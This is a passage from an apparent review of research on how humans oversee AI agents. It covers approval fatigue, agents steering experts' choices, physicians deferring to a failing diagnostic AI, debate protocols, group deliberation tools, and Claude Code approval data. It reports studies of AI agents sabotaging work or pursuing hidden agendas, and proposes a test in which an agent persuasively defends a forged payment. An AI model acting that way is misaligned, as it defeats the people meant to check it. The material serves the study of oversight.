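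The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but unless the vendor placed the planted command at random, some of the decline may come from differences between testers. Those who got through more than 50 requests may have been quick to approve them from the start.

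The 13.6 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of how often programmers notice danger in their own work. The testers were working on someone else's project, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. They could refuse the command, which met the condition of causal power, and could read it, which met at least part of the condition of epistemic access. They may have lacked attention, a reason to care, or both. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while real ones may be harder to spot.

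The comparison also covers only the dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, so a full comparison would need to include how often each side stopped safe commands. The table doesn't show how people would behave if the classifier filtered their requests first, either. They might pay more attention to the few that remained, or assume that the software had already removed any danger.

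Anthropic has an interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was letting the classifier replace human approval by default, a change that makes its agent more useful for long tasks. The study would be much more informative if an independent group repeated it with programmers working on their own projects. But the gap between 143 and 937 is so large that the artificial setting is unlikely to explain all of it.

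### Following a coin

A dangerous command should be blocked, but much expert work involves choosing between two reasonable options. People often assume that the expert still makes these choices when an agent does the rest. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) announced a trial of that assumption in October. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to use Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. All had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what causes what. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether the service raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, but had not said how to define productivity.

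Each analyst faced four decisions before making a final recommendation:

| Decision | One defensible option | Another |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after enrolment | Differences in level, after statistical adjustment |
| Which farms to cover | Those that enrolled | The whole membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | Larger producers more |

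A coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour for each decision, and the analysts did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly for its side, not falsify anything, and change its position if the data clearly went against it.

Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts followed the agent's preference 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the agent had had no influence. They chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds that in 77 per cent of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had taken a position switched 60 per cent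 of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 points more often than when it agreed.

When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If a company had tested its oversight by asking its analysts whether they had used their own judgement, many would have said yes.

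The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation to expand the service or end it. Analysts chose an option 17 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it (*p* = 0.069). If the agent's preference had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 7 per cent of the time, so the result is not significant by the usual 5 per cent standard. The agent's preference also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend something that contradicted their own estimate, but the evidence for this was weaker still (*p* = 0.110). With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of either size.

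The agent could still influence the recommendation without winning the final argument, because the earlier choices affected the estimate behind it. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 per cent. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or end the service from the coin flips alone, compared with 61 per cent from always guessing the more common recommendation. An approver who examines only the last step may therefore be checking a conclusion that earlier steps have largely determined.

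It is less clear that the analysts did anything wrong. Researchers usually define overreliance as accepting wrong advice, but both options were reasonable in each case. The agent did not deceive anyone, and the analysts knew little about farming. Someone with no view on whether to weight large farms more heavily loses nothing by following a sensible suggestion. Some of the analysts may also have considered the agent's argument and found it persuasive.

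An expert's own values and experience are supposed to guide the choice between defensible options. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative, so an analyst who simply accepted its argument had not compared the options. The board would have thought it was getting an expert's judgement on what productivity meant for its members, but in most cases it got the result of a coin flip. Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that the code and calculations in such an analysis can all be correct while the recommendation depends on choices its author barely considered, so a reviewer looking for mistakes would find none.

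In ordinary use, the agent's preferences are not set by a coin toss, which may make matters worse. When the researchers gave the agent no instructions about what to favour, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Analysts at different companies who mostly follow this agent would therefore share its preferences, whereas random preferences would at least differ from one analyst to another.

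Using the agent also seems to have improved the work. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. But the comparison group had only 11 people, who had chosen not to use AI, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026). The percentages therefore mean about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50, and people who decline to use AI may differ from those who accept it. If the gain is real, the agent helped the analysts carry out their analyses more competently while making them less independent in deciding what analysis to do.

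The trial had other limits. It used one task with invented data, and nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience. The agent was told to take a side, which may have made it more persuasive than one that merely favours a side by habit. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, but the finding that experts defer to the company's product reflects poorly on human oversight of it. Commercial interest is therefore less of a worry here than in the study of dangerous commands.

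The researchers suggest that an agent could ask for the user's opinion before giving its own, or present the best argument for each option. Other experiments have tested something close to each.

### Deciding first, then seeing the AI

Asking people to commit to an answer first is a form of "cognitive forcing", a technique meant to make them think about a case before a machine's answer influences them. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested it on 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that they were told had been 96 per cent accurate in tests.

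The AI's advice was right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In those last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half of the physicians saw the AI's advice before they listened. The other half listened and gave their own answer, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

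As the AI's accuracy fell, the physicians' fell too, from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block, physicians who decided before seeing the AI's advice were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake a physician made was an agreement with the AI. The 24 physicians who decided first agreed with it in about 115 of their 240 final answers, and the other 24 in about 85. Some of those would have been mistakes anyway, because heart sounds are hard to judge. But the group that decided first also recorded their unassisted answers, and from the second block onwards the physicians were less accurate with the AI's advice than those answers were. A physician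 who realised that the AI was always wrong in the last block could have scored 100 per cent there by reversing its advice.

Only 6 of the 48 mentioned the decline without prompting, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Those who decided before seeing the advice gave first answers that were about equally accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the physicians responded to disagreement by doubting themselves. If so, overseers who form an opinion first may abandon it as well as defend it. The same may have happened to the analysts who switched sides when their agent disagreed.

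The trial does not show that deciding first makes people worse in general. The groups were small, individual scores in the last block varied widely, and all the physicians saw the blocks in the same order. The mismatch between sound and picture also makes it hard to tell how much of the final result came from bad advice alone. The researchers wrote the AI's answers by hand to produce the error rates they wanted, and collected the data between October 2023 and May 2024. An AI used in a hospital would probably fail less abruptly, and the doctors there would be busier but know more about each patient. Deciding first may also help people keep their skills, but a single session cannot measure that.

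The physicians also got no feedback on their diagnoses, though Berger and colleagues consider such feedback very important. Even a little might have been enough to reveal the AI's decline. A system that is 96 per cent accurate makes four or more mistakes in a block of ten cases less than once in 2,000 blocks, so anyone who knew the right answers could have seen by the end of the second block that the AI was no longer that accurate. Without those answers, each physician saw only a growing number of disagreements with an AI that was supposed to be nearly perfect. They could override it whenever they liked, but they lacked epistemic access to the most important fact, how reliable it had become.

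Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to look for malfunctions across many patients, for example by tracking changes in how often a system reports a disease. This signal would have failed in their own trial. In the last ten recordings, the AI labelled the five abnormal ones normal and the five normal ones abnormal, so it reported the correct number of abnormal recordings. To detect the malfunction, a hospital would have had to compare the AI's answers with later, confirmed diagnoses.

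### Hearing both sides

The other remedy gives a person the best case for each answer. Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to supervise AI that knows more than people do. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge decides between them. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for the flaw. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer, much as the analysts' agent did.

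Early results were mixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did worse with a single consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate had the clearest advantage when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see, and that this advantage shrank when the judge could see all the evidence. They also point out that consultancy looks artificially weak when the consultant must defend answers it would not choose. An AI that a company uses will normally give the answer it rates as best, and will often be right.

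In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people under those more realistic conditions. In their first study, 192 participants talked to GPT-4 and then answered hard questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 answered about 75 per cent of the questions correctly, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This helped on questions that the model had got wrong, but gave no advantage overall.

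Both can be true because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. If hearing both sides raised accuracy by 9 points on those, a loss of 3 points on the other three-quarters would cancel the gain. An accounts department might still accept that trade, because phoning a few honest suppliers unnecessarily costs much less than paying one forged invoice. A method that doesn't change overall accuracy can therefore still be worthwhile if it replaces serious mistakes with less serious ones.

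In the second study, participants checked the model's long answers by researching them online, and some also received guidance from the model on how to do this. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This is discouraging because it suggests that checking more diligently doesn't necessarily make people more sceptical. People who start their search from the model's answer may mostly find reasons to believe it.

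Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known 2022 experiment in which people talking to a model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, without finding any flaw in its reasoning. That strategy works only as long as people know the answers to some questions that the model gets wrong, so it will help less as models improve.

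*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for debate. Across five experiments, human judges made 507 decisions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject, to test whether debate corrected mistakes or introduced them.

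Judges chose the true claim 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent of the time afterwards. When a single consultant argued for one side, which was false half of the time, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change too small to mean anything. Judges' accuracy on a related question that the debate had not covered rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but that change was far from significant.

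Debate therefore moved people towards the truth where one-sided advice did not. But the debate judges started below 50 per cent, the level expected from tossing a coin, and finished less than 8 points above it. Part of their improvement came from undoing false beliefs, and the judges in the consultancy group had less to undo because they started from a higher level. Combining several judges by weighted voting gave the highest result, 65.3 per cent. A company would not want to rely on a check that lets through more than a third of false claims, but such a check could still provide useful signals for training a model over thousands of cases.

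People cannot judge millions of cases, so developers would like weaker AI models to act as judges instead. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help such judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that a single adviser could help AI judges more than a debate could, but also did more damage when it was wrong.

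Elasky and colleagues tested when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate improved the judge's performance in three of the five combinations of models tested, with judges accepting 7 to 10 percentage points fewer incorrect solutions. Their explanation is that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution and the judge checks what the critic says. In the other two combinations, the judge treated the criticism as one more opinion to summarise and did less of its own checking when a critic was present.

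Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and all the judges were AI models. But the distinction suggests how to design a check for people. An accounts clerk who reads the critique "This invoice looks suspicious" can only decide whether to believe it. If the critique points out that the account number differs from the one on last month's invoice, she can compare the two and then telephone the supplier. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A single critique would cost much less to run than a full debate and give her less to read.

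Checks like this depend on the person as well as the procedure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates two ways in which a round of checking can fail: the check may pass a false claim even if the person does it properly, or the person may do it wrongly. Call the highest chance of the first *p* and of the second *q*. If each round fails independently of the others, the chance that a false claim survives *k* rounds is at most

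(p + q)^k

With *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.1, three rounds let through at most 2.7 per cent of false claims. If tiredness raises *q* to 0.6, they may let through up to 51 per cent. The rounds may also all fail for the same reason. If the clerk's screen shows a forged account number as the supplier's usual one, she can check the invoice against that number three times and approve the payment each time.

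## Experiments on groups that use AI to think together

A group helps if its members know different things and the right person's knowledge reaches the decision. Checking an invoice three times against the same forged record is no better than checking it once, but a colleague who remembers the supplier's real account number could catch the fraud. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, distinguish pooling, in which people answer separately and someone combines the answers, from collaboration, in which members respond to each other. Researchers have tried both with AI.

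### Gumballs and matrices

Rosenberg's conversational swarm is a form of collaboration in which AI agents carry the main points from one small discussion to the others. The software also estimates from the conversation how strongly people support each answer and calculates the group's result from these estimates, so nobody has to vote.

Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, tested the method on 241 people. All three worked for Unanimous AI, which makes the software. Participants had four minutes to choose among ten possible numbers of gumballs in a photographed jar. They did this both alone, in a survey, and in 47 linked groups of five or six.

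| Method | Error in gumballs | Error as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 361 | 55 |
| GPT-4 | 279 | 42 |
| Average of the survey answers | 163 | 25 |
| Swarm | 82 | 12 |

The swarm did best, but the experiment used only one jar, so it is unclear how often a swarm would do best. The significance test compared the swarm with the average individual, and the plain survey also beat the average individual easily. The same people used both methods, so seeing the photograph again may have helped whichever method came second.

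Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, joined by a co-author from Carnegie Mellon University, used a harder task in *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024). Groups of about 35 took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the piece that completes a visual pattern. Another 35 people took the test alone. The individuals averaged 45.7 per cent and the groups 80.5 per cent. On the harder half of the questions, the individuals averaged 29.5 per cent and the groups 70.1 per cent.

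The researchers converted the swarms' score into an IQ:

100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7) / 18.6 ≈ 128

Here 18.6 is the standard deviation of the individuals' scores. An IQ of 128 is at the 97th percentile only relative to those 35 paid survey-takers, because the researchers did not compare the swarms with the general population.

The researchers also simulated a simple vote by drawing individuals' answers at random, finding the most popular answer in each of six small groups, and then taking the most popular answer across the groups. This scored 64.1 per cent, so voting alone could account for about half of the swarms' advantage over individuals. The other half might come from the conversation, the AI agents carrying points between groups, or the software's estimates of support. The experiment can't separate these effects because it had no groups that talked without the AI agents.

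Independent evidence suggests that conversation alone could explain much of the improvement. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions alone and then tried to reach a consensus in small groups. The groups' average answer was more accurate than that of a large crowd that had not talked, even though no AI carried messages between the groups.

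They then replaced the people with AI. Three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, exchanged short messages until they agreed on an answer. The agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the models' first answers when counting disks in a jar, judging research papers and forecasting 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. In the jar task, showing the models each other's numbers helped less than letting them exchange messages. Their World Cup forecasts were about as accurate as a betting market's prices, although the models had no news from the year before the tournament.

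Three copies of the same model gained nothing from talking to each other. Discussion therefore helped only if the group's members differed, but they did not have to be human. Google's model alone still beat the mixed group at counting disks and forecasting football, and Anthropic's alone beat it at judging papers, though nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best at each task.

Discussion can also spread mistakes. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges and gave some of them a false belief at the start. In panels made from a single model, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while judges in a wrong minority adopted it only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels made from several models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. A person who alone has the right answer might face the same pressure in a meeting where everyone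 else has consulted the same model.

### Who drafts the agreement

Many group decisions have no correct answer to count or look up. For these, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the "Habermas Machine" at Google DeepMind. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The procedure has five steps:

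1. About five people privately write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements of the group's view.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the software uses these predictions as votes in a simulated election.
4. The participants rank the drafts they receive and write criticisms of the winner.
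5. The models produce revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the participants rank those.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. However, the mediators were not professionals, and in this comparison their statements did not go through a round of criticism and revision.

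In other groups, the machine seemed to bring people's views closer together. In one set, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not rise among people who only read and rated each other's opinions.

Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* praises the method for keeping human decision-making central. People supply the opinions and choose among the drafts they see, but the models write the drafts and select which ones are shown, so whoever runs the models can shape the agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Palomo Hernández's argument that the training data, the goal the designers set and the rule for combining preferences all contain a view of what deliberation is for. It also reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself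 did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that participants cannot interact with each other directly, which would make it harder for them to notice that a draft had left something out.

The rule for combining preferences can greatly affect the outcome, as a small example shows. Suppose four managers and the accounts clerk are discussing whether an AI agent may pay invoices without approval, and the software predicts the score out of ten that each person would give each of two drafts.

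| Draft | Each manager | Clerk | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may pay any invoice under €5,000 | 9 | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| Staff must first telephone about any new account number | 6 | 5 | 29 | 5 |

A rule that adds up the ratings selects the first draft, while one that protects the least satisfied person selects the second. Researchers tested both types of rule in an earlier version of the machine. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the rule as a "transparent lever" for deciding how much weight different perspectives get. It helps participants only if they know how the operator has set it and can object.

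The published version seems to have treated minorities fairly. They made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those written after the criticisms. Tessler and colleagues also found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements explained how people's opinions changed. These results are reassuring about the version tested, but an operator could train the models on different data or change the rule. An outside auditor could look for such changes by running the same opinions through several versions and comparing the statements.

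The machine also does not check facts. If the clerk objects to the first draft because she has just seen a forged letterhead, the software treats her objection as one person's opinion, even though the forgery may be the most important fact in the discussion. She can raise it again in the round of criticism, but the models still choose statements by how much people will like them. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation, which here might mean letting the clerk show her colleagues the letter.

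*Habermolt* (2026) suggests almost the opposite, that AI representatives could deliberate for people. When AI only mediates, people still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, so their attention limits how much the mediation can achieve. With an AI representative, the clerk would depend on it to recognise that the letter mattered.

### Why physicians improved on better models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) pooled answers to 2,133 written medical cases from an online training platform, with no discussion among the physicians. Physicians had supplied 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses, and five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each gave their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases. Four of the five models did better than the average physician, but adding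 a single physician's answers improved the results of every model, and groups of physicians and models did better than groups of either alone.

The software gave each diagnosis *d* a score:

score(*d*) = Σ *w* / *r*, summed over everyone who listed *d*

Here *r* is the diagnosis's position in someone's list, and *w* is a weight based on how accurate physicians, or that particular model, had been on other cases. Suppose that a patient has a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), and that a physician and two models with equal weights give these answers:

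| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Heart failure | Pulmonary embolism |
| Model A | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism |
| Model B | Pleurisy | Pulmonary embolism |

Pulmonary embolism scores 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5, and each of the others scores 1. The group gets the right answer although nobody put it first, because their mistakes were all different. If all three had put pneumonia first, it would have scored 3 and won.

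The physicians' mistakes differed from the models'. The best model left the correct diagnosis out of its list in 34 per cent of cases, and an individual physician listed it in about 30 per cent of those cases. At least one of the two therefore had the correct diagnosis in about 76 per cent of cases, compared with 66 per cent for the model alone and 51 per cent for the physician alone. Two models were more likely to share a mistake than a physician and a model were, so adding a physician could help more than adding a second model, even if the second model was more accurate than the physician.

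The physicians answered without seeing the models' lists, and software combined their answers with the models', so no physician had to notice when a model was wrong. A physician who saw a model's list first might have repeated its mistakes, as people often do when they work with an AI. The cases came from editors who may have chosen them for their teaching value, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what hospitals could expect.

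Asking several physicians about every patient would be expensive. Zöller and colleagues mention a cheaper method, the hybrid confirmation tree, which consults a second expert only when the first expert and the AI disagree, so it misses any mistake they both make. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a theory that people and AI combine best when the AI has useful digital data and people have useful knowledge from experience. Such knowledge would help most when the written record misleads the AI.

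### When people stop adding accuracy

Newer models leave people less to correct. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on 150 primary care cases. One of them, the clinical system Doctorina, gave a first diagnosis that matched the reference answer in 123 cases. At least one of the other four systems was right in 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina got wrong. So other models could now correct many of a model's mistakes, as physicians did in the study by Zöller and colleagues. All five systems were wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician was wrong too. But eight cases are very few, and if everyone disagrees with the reference answer, that answer may be wrong.

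Pooling also failed to help in a tournament of predictions about business ventures. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone, and neither did any other pairing of a person and a model. The people and models made their predictions separately, so the result does not rule out a benefit from working together.

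Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for cases where people could help. Their test covered general knowledge, long documents, factual claims and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 per cent of the questions correctly, and a majority vote of people recruited online answered 49.9 per cent. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have reached about 78 per cent. The best method they tried reached 69.3 per cent, a gain over the model alone of about four questions out of 952, too small to distinguish from chance.

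The method chose between the two based on their confidence, but the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped them on the questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Experts might have done better than the online participants, especially on the scientific questions.

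Including people still improves results considerably on some tasks. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), mixed groups of people and AI scored 87.8 on a creative search task, compared with 72.8 for groups that combined Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT 5.1 and about 65 for groups that used only one of those models.

The abilities of the people using the AI may matter too. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied 26 teams of three, 14 of which could use a language model, and reached the conclusion in its title. Some participants adopted the model's forecast, some used it to check their own, and others reasoned back and forth with the model. They chose these styles themselves, so the study cannot show that teaching people a better style would improve their forecasts.

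The benefit of including people therefore depends on what they know that is not available to the models. The benefit was small or absent when everyone answered the same written questions. Xu and colleagues used a small model, so people may add even less to stronger ones. An accounts department, for example, gains more from including its clerks if they have learned things from suppliers that are not on the invoice.

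### Stopping a more capable system that is wrong

These studies measured accuracy, agreement and satisfaction. Rosenberg and colleagues also report that people in an earlier swarm trial wrote more than people in an ordinary chat room, preferred the swarm and felt they had more influence. None of this shows that a group could detect and stop a more capable system that was making a serious mistake.

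A group that catches none of an agent's errors can even have higher accuracy than one that catches them all. If five of the agent's 100 proposed payments are to fraudsters, a group that approves everything is right 95 per cent of the time, while a group that stops all five but also delays six genuine payments is right 94 per cent of the time.

Carro and colleagues came closest to testing this, because their human judges had to decide whether a more capable model was arguing for a true or a false claim. After reading a debate between two copies of the model, some judges discussed it in small groups, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Accuracy among judges who discussed it with two other AI models went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could easily be chance. Neither kind of discussion measurably improved judges' accuracy beyond what they had achieved by reading the debate.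 The judges also had no AI action to stop, since they only chose between two written claims.

Xu and colleagues also tested how well people and GPT-5-mini detect deception. In one set of questions, people detected a hidden agenda in 83.3 per cent of conversations and the model in 81.7 per cent, a difference of one conversation out of 60. In another set, on sabotage by AI agents, people were right 42.2 per cent of the time and the model 57.8 per cent. People tended to notice signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model detected sabotage hidden in routine operations.

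Xu and colleagues also had the model divide each question into smaller tasks and give people the ones in which it had low confidence. This did not help at all on the deception questions. People cannot find a problem if the system that organises their work directs them to other questions. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced tasks about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was deceiving anyone.

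Groups of AI models may do part of this job without people. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that three different models were better at detecting sabotage by a stronger agent after talking to each other.

A direct test would give groups real power over a capable agent and plant errors in its work. For example, each group could spend an hour supervising an agent that pays invoices in a simulated company, and could press a button to stop any payment within ten minutes. In each session, the researchers would replace one genuine payment with a forgery and have the agent defend it as persuasively as it could. They would also give one participant evidence that the agent lacked, such as a letter from the real supplier. The researchers would compare several arrangements, without telling the groups how many errors to expect.

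| Arrangement | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| One person with all the evidence | Whether a group does better than a well-informed individual |
| Separate groups of five, then a vote | How much ordinary discussion achieves |
| A swarm whose AI relays use the same model as the agent | Whether the relays share the agent's mistakes and drop the objection |
| A swarm whose AI relays use a different model | Whether more varied AI helps the evidence to spread |
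| AI monitors with the same evidence and no people | Whether people add anything |

The main results would be the share of forgeries each arrangement stopped in time and the share of genuine payments it stopped by mistake. The researchers should also record whether anyone mentioned the letter, how many groups heard about it, and whether they acted on it. If the participant with the letter raised it and no other group heard about it, the relays failed. If everyone heard about it and still approved the payment, the problem was persuasion or inattention. In some sessions, the researchers could instruct a relay not to pass on any mention of the letter, to see whether people would notice.

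Such a test would need about 97 planted errors per arrangement to distinguish a detection rate of 60 per cent from one of 40 per cent by the usual statistical standards. With one error per session and 35 people per swarm, each of the two swarm arrangements would need nearly 3,400 people. Planting several errors in a session would require fewer people, but participants who had already found two errors would probably watch more closely than people whose agent is almost always right.

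## How people supervise agents in everyday use

In ordinary work, nobody plants errors for people to catch, and most users have seen their agent succeed far more often than fail. Companies that sell agents can observe how people supervise them under these conditions, in far more sessions than any experiment could include. Their records show what people approved and when they intervened, but seldom whether a different choice would have prevented harm.

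### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asked for approval before each action, but users could turn this off. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question or when the user stops it.

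The two trends seem to conflict, since one suggests more trust and the other less. But someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Someone who has turned approvals off can only watch and step in. Suppose that everyone, whatever their experience, interrupts 1 per cent of turns in sessions with approvals and 21 per cent in sessions without. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rates are

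newcomers: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5 per cent

experienced users: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9 per cent

A move from approving to watching could therefore explain the whole increase. But only that pair of rates fits both figures, and a 21-fold difference is large, so something else probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who dislike working with an agent may also give up long before their 750th session.

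Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. They show that someone was paying attention, but not that that person would have caught a dangerous action. The most common reason, in 32 per cent of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted. Most turns may have needed no correction, so this is not evidence of neglect.

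Between August and December, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic therefore treats more intervention by customers and less by staff as good signs. Both interpretations may be correct, but the number of interventions isn't enough to confirm either.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent, with about twelve for users who seemed expert in the task and about five for novices.

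Expertise also seemed to help when sessions ran into trouble. Novices gave up on 19 per cent of these sessions without getting any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. However, Claude judged each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way round, so a session that went well for other reasons could have made its user look more expert.

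### What a 97 per cent approval rate can mean

When people do review single actions, they nearly always approve them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and suggested that many of them click by reflex. They may, but the approval rate alone does not show it. If a share *r* of requests deserves refusal, and a reviewer refuses a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the sound ones, then

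approval rate = 1 − r × d − (1 − r) × f

Very different reviewers can produce the same result. The table shows three who each receive 1,000 requests.

| Reviewer | Requests that deserve refusal | Bad requests refused | Sound requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses 3 per cent at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% |
| Catches the only danger, but is fussy | 1 | 1 | 29 | 97% |

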